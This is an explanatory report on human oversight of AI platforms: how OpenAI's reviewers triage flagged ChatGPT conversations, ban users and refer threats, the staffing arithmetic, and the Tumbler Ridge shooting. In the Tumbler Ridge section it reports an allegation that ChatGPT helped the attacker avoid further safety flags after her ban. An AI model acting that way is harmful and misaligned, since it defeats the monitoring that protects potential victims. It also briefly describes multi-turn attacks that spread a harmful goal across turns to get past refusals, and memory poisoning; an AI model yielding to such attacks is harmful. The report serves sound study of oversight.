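# Human moderation and human oversight of AI platforms

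## The argument for having people ready to intervene

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Airlines, nuclear plants and factories put people in charge of automatic equipment decades ago, and much of what researchers know about overseers comes from those industries. In this report, "AI platforms" covers chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and social networks that use AI to police what people post. On these platforms, software usually makes the first check. A classifier, which is a program that sorts content into categories such as "possible threat" or "no concern", flags an item for further review. A human moderator may then read it and let it pass, ban the user, or escalate the case to someone with more expertise or authority.

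Companies, regulators and critics disagree about how much of this work people should do. Meta and TikTok are handing more of it to AI models. Some researchers and former moderators want trained staff ready to step in. European Union law already requires human oversight for the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight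 is effective if it makes harms rarer and less severe, so a reviewer who approves every case and prevents no harm is not providing effective oversight.

"Human oversight does not arise incidentally," they write. It is "deliberate" in that an organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure.

Oversight can happen before an action, during it or afterwards, and the timing changes what the job demands. For example, ChatGPT's payment feature requires the user to confirm every purchase beforehand, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). An approver controls the pace, because nothing happens until they approve it. Someone monitoring a livestream has only minutes to intervene while the harm unfolds. Review afterwards, such as hearing a banned user's appeal or searching a month of logs for a pattern,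 can often wait a few days. It can't prevent the harm that prompted it, but it can correct a wrong decision and lead to changes in the system.

Almost nobody wants a person to approve every action. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) propose basing the requirement on risk. Low-risk actions could run automatically, medium-risk actions would need approval from a person with the evidence on screen, and high-risk actions would have to pass an independent check.

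Moderators also differ from quality raters, who score a model's answers so that the company can improve the model, and do not police its users. One person may do both jobs. In LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation’s mental health'*, Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok videos from 2022 to 2025, describes helping to train the company's AI on footage that the software and the human teams judged in parallel. But a company that employs thousands of raters may still have very few people who could suspend a dangerous account immediately.

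### Five premises

The case for keeping such people in place runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems, and the uses people find for them, change faster than tests and rules.
2. Some failures therefore appear only in use.
3. Automated monitors miss context and intent.
4. Some decisions, such as a ban, a report to the police or the shutdown of a system, need an accountable person.
5. A company cannot recruit, train and authorise such people once a failure has begun.

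Hence the capacity must exist beforehand.

This chain is a reconstruction, and its supporters have different worries. Kasneci and Kasneci are perhaps closest to the whole of it. They want institutions to keep "a real capacity to slow, challenge, and, when necessary, stop the system". Jillian York and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, accept in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) that platforms will go on automating. Their sequel, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (2026), discusses what companies and policymakers owe in return. Gilbert draws on her experience as a volunteer Reddit moderator in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). She writes that since ChatGPT appeared, moderators have had the new job of keeping machine-written text from crowding out human contributors,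 and she expects the internet's shared spaces to fail without "people on the ground".

### How well the premises hold up

The use of AI platforms is changing quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026, according to figures that the Chinese technology site IT之家 compiled from OpenAI's announcements in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). It gained the last 200 million in about 60 days. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, says in Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI* that people first used it for help with writing and code and have since asked it about health, money and other people. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that are always on and act without a prompt. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a series of actions with little step-by-step direction. Mediasat reports that by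 December dots could log in to users' website accounts and, for some American subscribers, pay for things.

Models can also work for longer on their own. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, rates a model by how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks it can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's November 2026 update put the newest models at about a working week, with the time doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes those last two figures from The Information, not directly from METR.

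These figures are also uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and left METR without a reliable upper limit. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work, which is messier than a benchmark. The premise doesn't depend on the exact figure, though, because testing has fallen behind when a new model nearly exhausts the test set. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The figures are weaker evidence about rules, since they indicate how much a legislature would have to keep up with but not how slowly it moves.

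The second premise is that fast change produces failures that appear only in use. This can happen because testers can sample only the uses they have thought of. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how a model may behave well when testers put one request at a time, yet fail over a long conversation, because a user can spread a harmful goal across many innocent-looking turns and learn from each refusal. Some systems also keep a memory between sessions, so false or malicious text from one conversation can affect another much later. Their article is a perspective piece that draws on other people's experiments, and it does not estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They also recommend tests that simulate long interactions, which would catch some of these failures before release. The second premise is therefore true of some failures, and of fewer as testing improves.

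Opponents most dispute the claim about context and intent. Ouazar told LBC that TikTok's AI could not distinguish someone holding a knife to commit a crime from someone who was cooking. CyberWell, a group that tracks antisemitism online, raised a similar concern with the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* lists the need for contextual interpretation among the persistent problems relevant to language models. METR's November tests support the same concern less directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

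This evidence doesn't settle the matter. Ouazar lost her job when TikTok cut 400 moderators in London, and her experience of its software ends in 2025. METR's tasks concern AI research, which is very different from spotting a threat in a video. More fundamentally, software may misjudge intent because it reasons badly or because the excerpt doesn't contain the answer. Replacing the software with a person helps with bad reasoning, but if the excerpt lacks the answer, a person may do no better. Either would need more information, such as whether the writer is drafting a thriller.

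Accountability is a separate reason for human oversight, since it would apply even if the software were always right. Digi.no's *Menneskelig kontroll av KI*, a Norwegian commentary on human control of AI, gives the usual argument that a person has to answer for the decision because nobody can hold an AI system legally or morally responsible. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adds that oversight preserves human judgment in decisions that affect people's lives. York and McSherry recall that their organisation was already asking in 2020 for automated moderation that users could easily appeal, and an appeal is little use unless someone can reverse the result. Still, an executive can answer for ten thousand automatic bans without reading any of them. The accountability argument is most convincing for decisions that are rare, grave and hard to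 undo, such as a report to the police.

The fifth premise concerns time, as a TikTok livestream from 2026 illustrates. A blogger harmed himself on camera, and the stream stayed up for about 15 minutes while viewers reported it thousands of times. No company could hire and brief a moderator in 15 minutes. TikTok already had one available, but a spokesperson said that after the company's AI flagged the video within minutes and sent it to the moderator, the moderator got an "error" message while trying to take it down. Companies therefore have to prepare the controls as well as the staff. The premise is weaker for review after the event, because a company can sometimes staff that later.

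Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the people standing ready improve on the software they watch and that they prevent enough harm to justify their cost. Experiments on overseers cast some doubt on the first requirement.

### What overseers need

A person can hold the title of overseer but have no way to change anything. This is nominal oversight, which Kasneci and Kasneci call "fictional human oversight". To distinguish it from real oversight, they propose asking whether reviewers have expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection. Together these make up an institution's oversight capacity.

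| Condition | What it requires | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Overseers know the subject well enough to spot a mistake | A senior radiologist can see the bleed that an AI tool missed on a brain scan; the hospital's accountant can't |
| Time | Each case gets enough minutes for real thought | A lecturer with 82 machine-graded answers and 20 minutes has less than 15 seconds for each |
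| Evidence | Overseers see the material behind a verdict | A bank clerk can judge a blocked card payment with the account history on screen, but not from the word "suspicious" |
| Authority | Overseers can change the outcome themselves or reach someone who can | A cashier sees that the till has the wrong price, and the only key that corrects it is in the pocket of a manager who has gone home |
| Organisational protection | Nobody suffers for a reasonable intervention that turns out to be unnecessary | A factory worker stops the line over a strange noise, the noise proves harmless, and the worker keeps the bonus |

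The lecturer's problem comes from an exercise in which Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants often went through the answers one at a time, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

Faas and colleagues build on a different account, a philosophical one by Sterz and others, which holds that overseers are effective if and only if they have the power to alter events, know enough to recognise a risk, control their own conduct (they are not exhausted, for instance), and intend to do the job properly. The five conditions are easier to check from outside because they describe what an employer must supply rather than the overseer, although the two accounts overlap. Even a conscientious reviewer will become less careful if the employer pays for speed, and Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward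 people for accepting the AI's output quickly.

Kasneci and Kasneci propose the five conditions but don't claim to have shown that an institution which meets all of them will catch its failures. They suggest that an organisation can check by recording how long reviewers spend on a case, planting known errors to see how many the reviewers catch, and counting how often reviewers overrule the system. If reviewers approve nearly everything, the approval rate alone isn't enough to determine whether the AI is very good or the reviewers aren't really checking its work.

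### Four rival views

Meta argues that automated systems now moderate better than people. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that in Meta's tests since March, language models made 13 percent fewer errors than people and caught 10 percent more real violations, though it also quotes an insider who disagrees. Scale also favors automation. If one ChatGPT user in a thousand set off a single flag each week, moderators would have 1.2 million flags to review weekly, which at three minutes each is full-time work for about 1,500 people. On this view, a human reviewer is a slower and less consistent classifier, and money spent on reviewers would prevent more harm if it were spent on better software.

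Others think that having a person in the process gives false assurance. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. The Digi.no commentary concludes that human control can become a costly illusion in which someone is responsible for a system but has no real means of steering it. AI systems produce too much, too quickly, for people to check continuously, and people who do nothing but approve outputs gradually lose the skill to object. The commentary proposes that people set limits and stopping rules in advance, with technical emergency brakes. It points to a framework that Singapore launched in January 2026, under which an AI agent works within fixed bounds and a person approves only critical or irreversible steps.

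The privacy objection would hold even if every moderator were excellent. People tell a chatbot things about their health or their marriage that they would tell nobody else. Those who raise this objection believe a stranger does harm just by reading such a conversation, even if no report follows. Users who expect someone to read their conversations may also stop asking for help. A larger and better-equipped staff makes the problem worse because it reads more conversations.

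A last group would put the effort earlier, into safer design or slower release. They argue that if a product needs people permanently on standby to catch its failures, the company should have fixed it or held it back. Rapid development strengthens this argument, because overseers who learned their job on last year's models may not understand this year's. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026, found that the company had made roughly two years' worth of progress in one. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors), offers an alternative: "The labs could choose to stop." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown.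 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed.

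## How OpenAI's reviewers check flagged ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, describes how the company deals with ChatGPT users who may be planning to hurt someone. Software flags worrying conversations, trained staff read them, and a small number of cases go to the police. Because this is the company's own account, it is better evidence of what OpenAI asks of its reviewers than of what they do in practice.

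### One conversation, from flag to appeal

A man might tell ChatGPT over three evenings that his former manager ruined his life, then ask on the fourth when the staff car park usually empties. He may be planning to attack her, but he may also be writing a crime novel or hoping to return a company laptop without meeting her.

ChatGPT responds first, without human involvement. OpenAI trains the model to refuse instructions that would help someone commit violence, to keep answering neutral questions about the subject, and to notice when a pattern across a long conversation is more worrying than any single message. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically if the user appears to be fixating on violence. OpenAI may pause an account after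 several such chats.

Separate monitoring software examines what the user writes and how the account behaves. It includes classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps), blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. A blocklist would be little use against the car-park question, which contains no suspicious word. Unless the software connects the question with the three evenings before, probably nobody at OpenAI will read the conversation.

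OpenAI's 2024 transparency report for the European Union says the company also finds cases through outside reports and through human investigators who search for particular abuses, such as fraud. But while viewers can report a livestream, nobody except the user sees a private chat as it happens. ChatGPT's reviewers therefore depend on software to find cases even more than a social network's moderators do.

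A trained reviewer reads each conversation the software flags. (The contractors who read ordinary chats for OpenAI are quality raters, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*.) The reviewer can look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and relevant patterns of behaviour over time. This context would help a great deal in the car park example, where twelve chapters of a crime novel would explain the flagged exchange. OpenAI justifies human review by arguing that software can miss intent. The reviewer then decides whether to dismiss the case, give it low priority, treat it as a breach of the rules or escalate it.

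OpenAI is less clear about whether a person reads every flag. The April description implies that someone does, but *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), which the company updated six days later, says only that staff "may review flagged content". The 2024 EU report describes software that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings automatically and can cut off an account after repeated misuse. It adds that the violations behind a closed account typically come from manual review, so a person has usually judged the individual offences even if software adds them up.

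If the reviewer finds an offence serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. In Futurism, Al-Sibai quotes an earlier OpenAI post saying that a small team of reviewers is "authorized to take action, including banning accounts". A ban stops ChatGPT from helping the man, but he can switch to another company's chatbot right away, and the ban doesn't protect his former manager, who doesn't know about the conversation.

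Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation. Investigators rate the risk using structured criteria, which generally means checking the same factors for everyone instead of relying on an overall impression. OpenAI doesn't list the factors in its description, but they might include whether the man owns a weapon or has already visited the car park. Structured criteria should make two investigators more likely to agree, though both could still be wrong.

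OpenAI refers a user to the police only if it concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The user doesn't have to name a target, a weapon and a time, because OpenAI deliberately keeps the criteria flexible to cover people planning violence who leave out such details. This flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a particular decision followed the rule. In 2025, OpenAI decided that the future Tumbler Ridge attacker had not met the threshold for referral.

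OpenAI's accounts differ on who makes the decision. In the earlier post that Al-Sibai quotes, human reviewers determine whether a threat is imminent. In the April description, mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, said that experts in the legal team make the judgment calls. He was testifying to a British public inquiry into the background of the murder of three girls in 2024.

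These accounts may describe different stages of one process. If Fishman's account holds generally, the person who first reads the conversation can ban the man but can't decide alone to report him to the police. This protects users from one reviewer's hasty judgment, but it also delays reports when OpenAI considers harm imminent. The April description sets no time limit for the investigation.

A referral also changes who checks the evidence before the police get it. OpenAI (2026) requires American police who request the content of a user's chats to bring a warrant or its equivalent, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. When OpenAI reports a user without a police request, its own staff judge whether there is an emergency. The company that reads the chats then also decides when to share them, which gives people who already dislike the idea of a stranger reading their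 chats another reason for concern.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's queries, without ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right, the investigators had less context than OpenAI's reviewers. OpenAI cites the arrest as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. The referral may well have saved a child, but the arrest can't establish that because the man's guilt is disputed.

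Someone who thinks a ban was a mistake can appeal by email or through OpenAI's support staff. He can include relevant evidence, such as the novel's manuscript, and he gets his account back if the appeal succeeds. According to the 2024 EU report, a person reads the appeal. The April description mentions appeals against enforcement decisions but no way to contest a referral, so if the man were referred, he would have to explain himself to the police.

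### Abuse images, self-harm and alerts to families

OpenAI handles some dangers by other routes, and the reviewer has a different question to answer in each.

| Concern | What software does | What a person decides | Who outside OpenAI may hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence against others | Flags conversations and accounts | Whether to dismiss, ban, escalate or refer | Police |
| Images of child sexual abuse | Scans uploads and temporarily removes suspect ones | Whether the image is illegal | The US child-protection clearing house, then police |
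| Self-harm by an adult | Flags the conversation and warns the user that a notice may follow | Whether the concern is serious | A contact whom the user chose beforehand |
| Acute distress in a teenager | Flags possible signs | Whether the signs point to acute distress | Parents with a linked account |

Moderators reviewing images have to decide what a picture shows, which is usually easier than predicting what a person will do. OpenAI compares uploads with a database of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and uses classifiers from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to find new material. If a moderator decides that an image is illegal, OpenAI permanently removes it and reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house. NCMEC's staff review the report and send it to law enforcement. Nobody has to show that further harm is imminent.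 A legal image can still break OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI also announced new measures to interrupt typed requests related to child sexual abuse in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that ChatGPT removes the conversation, pauses access for 24 hours and points the user to specialist help.

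Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* gives a slightly different version, in which OpenAI suspends accounts only in some cases and has set no standard length for suspensions. Permanent closure needs a separate review. Users can appeal a suspension, but the flagged chat disappears from their history and they can't reopen it, so anyone who thinks the software misread an innocent question has to make their case from memory.

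OpenAI has been more reluctant to involve the authorities in self-harm cases. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an earlier company statement that OpenAI was not referring these cases to the police "to respect people's privacy". ChatGPT shows crisis lines instead, and since May 2026 OpenAI may also notify a friend or relative.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name one other adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept the invitation. If software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be notified and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. If the reviewers agree that it may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that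 self-harm came up in a worrying way, without a transcript. The user or the contact can end the arrangement at any time.

OpenAI says that a person reviews every notice before it goes out and that it tries to do this in under an hour. That may be too long for someone in immediate danger, though it is reasonable for someone whose mood has been sinking for days. The target is also hard to staff. Keeping one reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes nearly six people reviewing for 30 hours each, not counting holiday cover. OpenAI would need another six for each additional language in which it wanted a fluent reader always available.

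The design partly addresses the privacy objection, because users choose whether to take part and who will be told. But a stranger at OpenAI still reads the conversation, and the feature covers only people who set it up beforehand, which someone in a crisis may not have done.

Parents of teenagers get alerts on similar terms. They can't read the chats, and an alert contains only what they need to help. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that parents of linked accounts are also alerted to breaches of the rules on violent threats. According to CNA, an outside test by the non-profit Common Sense Media found in October 2026 that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all when accounts held conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The software may have missed these conversations, in which case better software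 would help, or a reviewer may have read them and judged them less serious, in which case it would not.

### The published numbers

OpenAI's largest enforcement count is its child abuse reports to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's system for reporting online exploitation. It sent 947 in the first half of 2024. Its child-safety report lists 75,027 for the first half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day.

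The first of these jumps is 79-fold, but that doesn't mean abuse rose 79-fold. OpenAI announced the partnership behind its Thorn scanning only in April 2024, so the company was probably searching much more thoroughly by 2025. If people upload 10,000 abusive images in each of two years, and software finds 1% of them in the first year and half in the second, reports rise from 100 to 5,000. ChatGPT also gained users over the period, which would raise the count even if the software and the rate of abuse stayed the same.

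The number of reports can exceed the number of cases. OpenAI says that it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes supplementary reports with more information about the worst cases.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals for violence between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests. If the number rises next quarter, the cause could be more plots, better software or a lower threshold. These referrals, which OpenAI initiates, are separate from the requests that governments send to the company. In the first half of 2026, governments sent 620 requests for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies.

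European law also requires OpenAI to publish data on its moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read that year's spreadsheets, which cover only users in the EU. The letter has no totals for reviewers, appeals or reversed decisions. According to the letter, the count of service suspensions includes users who only received a warning, and a median time of "0 hours" means between one and 30 minutes. The median for a broad category is the unweighted median of its subcategories' medians, so a subcategory with three reports can count as much as one with 3,000.

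Reversals show where reviewers or software made mistakes. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act, or about 50 million decisions. People mostly appeal when they think they have a case, so the error rate across all decisions is probably much lower. The reversal rate for ChatGPT bans would give some idea of how often OpenAI wrongly bans users, such as novelists.

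OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with the first covering the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to including bans, referrals by country or the number of chats that software ends. The April description also leaves out how many reviewers there are, how long they spend on a case and how many flags they dismiss.

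OpenAI's account best supports two of the five conditions for real oversight, evidence and authority, because reviewers see the surrounding conversation and can ban people. It also mentions training, which is some sign of expertise. It doesn't show whether reviewers have enough time, or what happens to one who escalates a case that turns out to be harmless.

Anthropic also leaves police referrals to its staff. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two occasions within six weeks when the company voluntarily reported a conversation with its chatbot Claude to the police. In one case, in San Francisco, a user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, found no published threshold for either report. OpenAI has at least stated its test in general terms. The two Anthropic cases are only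 those that became public, so their number can't be compared with OpenAI's 200. Kumari reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commissioned joint guidance on what to do when someone discloses child abuse to an AI system.

### How many reviewers would it take?

A rough calculation shows which factors determine the size of the review team. OpenAI states that it has 1.2 billion weekly users, and all the other numbers in the calculation are assumptions.

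Suppose that one user in a million is a real threat in a given week, which makes 1,200 people. The classifier catches 90% of them, or 1,080, and misses 120. It also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, which produces about 120,000 false positives, meaning harmless users whom it flagged as dangerous. Precision is the share of flagged users who really are threats:

1,080 ÷ (1,080 + 120,000) ≈ 0.9%

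The classifier wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless users, but they outnumber dangerous users by a million to one, so 111 of every 112 flags are false.

If each flag takes ten minutes, the week's flags take about 20,200 hours. A reviewer who reads cases for 30 hours a week gets through 180 of them, so OpenAI would need about 670 reviewers, or one for every 1.8 million weekly users. A company of this size could afford that many, which weakens the claim that scale rules out human review. But the estimate depends heavily on the time per case. OpenAI would need about 200 reviewers at three minutes per case and about 2,000 at half an hour, which is plausible if the reviewer reads back through several months of chats.

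The table compares two ways to reduce the classifier's wrong flags to one in every 100,000 harmless users. In the first, the software becomes better at distinguishing threats from harmless users and still catches 90% of the threats. In the second, OpenAI keeps the same software but sets it to flag only the more blatant cases, so the share of threats it catches falls, here to an assumed 70%.

| Per week | Starting point | Better software | Stricter flagging |
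|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats caught | 1,080 | 1,080 | 840 |
| Real threats missed | 120 | 120 | 360 |
| Harmless users flagged | 120,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Reviewers needed | 670 | 73 | 71 |

Both changes reduce the number of reviewers needed by about 600. They differ little in precision or total wages, but stricter flagging misses an additional 240 dangerous people every week.

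According to Kumari, OpenAI's new image classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% in internal evaluations while finding roughly as many abusive ones. If these early results hold, the classifier almost doubles precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, because about the same number of abusive images is now found among 52 flags instead of 100. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) gives the same figures but attributes them to early testing with partners. Neither article gives the precision itself, which could have risen from about 5% to 10% or from about 45% to 90%. Violent intent is harder to recognise than an abusive image, so a similar gain may be much harder to achieve for threats.

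The calculation also suggests why OpenAI has a second stage of investigation. Even if reviewers wrongly escalated only 1% of harmless cases, they would send 1,200 harmless people a week to the investigators, more than the 1,080 real threats among the cases they review. If every escalation became a police report, most of the people OpenAI reported would be harmless.

The actual number of referrals is far lower, at more than 200 in a quarter, or about 15 a week. Truly imminent threats may be much rarer than one in a million, or most dangerous users may deserve a ban but not a police report. OpenAI may also miss a great many dangerous users.

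If there were only 15 threats a week and the classifier caught all of them, the company would still need about 670 reviewers, because false positives make up nearly all the work. Each reviewer would see a real threat about once in 44 weeks, and staying alert for something that rare is a very different job from finding one or two a week, as in the starting example.

False positives also reduce privacy. In the starting example, reviewers read the conversations of 120,000 harmless people every week, or more than six million readings a year. Better software would cut that to about 600,000 a year. People who worry about privacy or cost therefore have reason to want fewer flags, and only those who worry about missed threats have reason to object.

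Missed threats are also the errors on which OpenAI has the least data. The company can count the false positives that reviewers dismiss, but it can't count threats that never reach a reviewer. OpenAI could have staff read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but in the starting example 120 missed threats are spread among 1.2 billion users, so staff would have to read the chats of about ten million people to find one. Kasneci and Kasneci's idea of planting known errors is far more practical. OpenAI's staff could write realistic threatening conversations, feed them through the system and see how many reach a reviewer, although they would learn only about the kinds of threat they had thought of.

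Investigators find other misses after an attack, when they search the attacker's devices and accounts. According to HeadTopics, the Southport Inquiry reviewed a list of more than 30 cases, involving eleven models, in which AI had allegedly helped someone plan a mass-casualty attack. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from such a list, because nobody knows how many plots the companies' software caught or how many plotters gave up. For each case, investigators would also need to know whether the software failed to flag the conversation or a person read it and decided not to call the police.

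## The Tumbler Ridge case: a flagged account that was not reported to police

OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in northern British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned her in June 2025 but did not call the police. On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

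The case suggests that having people ready to intervene is not enough. OpenAI staff reviewed the attacker's account eight months before the attack but did not report it to police at the time. The case also weakens the argument for spending the money on better software instead, because OpenAI's software had already flagged the account.

### What OpenAI confirms and what others allege

OpenAI first confirmed the flag and the ban ten days after the attack, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). It gave a fuller account on 26 February, two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers, in a letter from its vice president of global policy to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then found a breach of OpenAI's rules. But "based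 on what we could see at that time", the company did not identify planning that met its threshold for a referral to police.

O'Leary also disclosed a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after the killer's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

The Wall Street Journal, relying on unnamed sources, reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some safety staff wanted to alert the police, but the company decided against it, as Vennavally-Rao recounts in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (2026). O'Leary's letter mentions no disagreement.

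Survivors and victims' families go further in their lawsuits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports their allegations that the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", a safety team recommended a referral, and company leaders vetoed it. The plaintiffs say that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and that the company put its reputation first. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. Kwon's denial addresses the claim about Lehane, but not whether safety staff recommended a referral or who turned them down.

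British Columbia makes similar allegations in its own suit. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province draws on whistleblowers and the Journal's reporting, so the complaint and the newspaper are not fully independent sources. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

The first public account of the chats came in September 2026 from Mark Follman of the American magazine Mother Jones, who told Vennavally-Rao that he had reviewed "significant portions" of them. He describes long fantasies about mass killings, talk of becoming notorious, discussions of firearms and explosives, and uploaded images of violence and self-harm. He reports that ChatGPT sometimes refused to engage, but also that it helped her avoid further flags after the ban. He says OpenAI declined to answer his questions. Mother Jones published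 a second report in November, about conversations on guns, and Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's departing attorney general, called the details "deeply disturbing", according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

OpenAI's lawyers told the court in November that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. They also said that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports these figures. They are compatible with Follman's description, since a person can write at length about killing people without naming a place.

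### The old referral threshold and the revised one

In 2025 OpenAI looked for credible and imminent planning when deciding whether to report an account to police. In ordinary use, a threat is credible if the person might carry it out, and imminent if it may happen soon. With advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible about target, means and timing.

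O'Leary does not say that the old criteria required all three details, but the revision suggests that their absence counted heavily against a referral. She also uses the word "planning" when describing 2025 and "risk" when describing the new criteria. A reviewer can look for a plan in the text of a chat, but assessing risk means judging the person who wrote it. Psychologists can contribute more to that judgment than to a search for dates and addresses.

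The table applies the two thresholds to three invented users. OpenAI might decide any of these cases differently.

| What the user does | Old threshold | Revised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Names a former boss, says he has bought a knife and mentions Friday | Referral | Referral |
| Writes for weeks about wanting to kill people and asks about guns, but gives no place or date | Probably no referral | Referral if experts judge the danger real and close |
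| Sends numbered chapters of a thriller and asks for help with the dialogue | No referral | No referral, unless something else suggests real intent |

The revision matters most for people like the second user. They are also the hardest to assess, because some are dangerous and many are angry, ill or making things up.

OpenAI kept the word "imminent", which is hard to reconcile with the facts of this case. A reviewer who had foreseen an attack eight months later could still have concluded that it wasn't imminent. Yet O'Leary wrote that under the enhanced protocol OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. Perhaps the messages looked more urgent in June than the eight-month delay suggests. Otherwise, "imminent" must now cover dangers with no known date, which makes the requirement much weaker than it appears.

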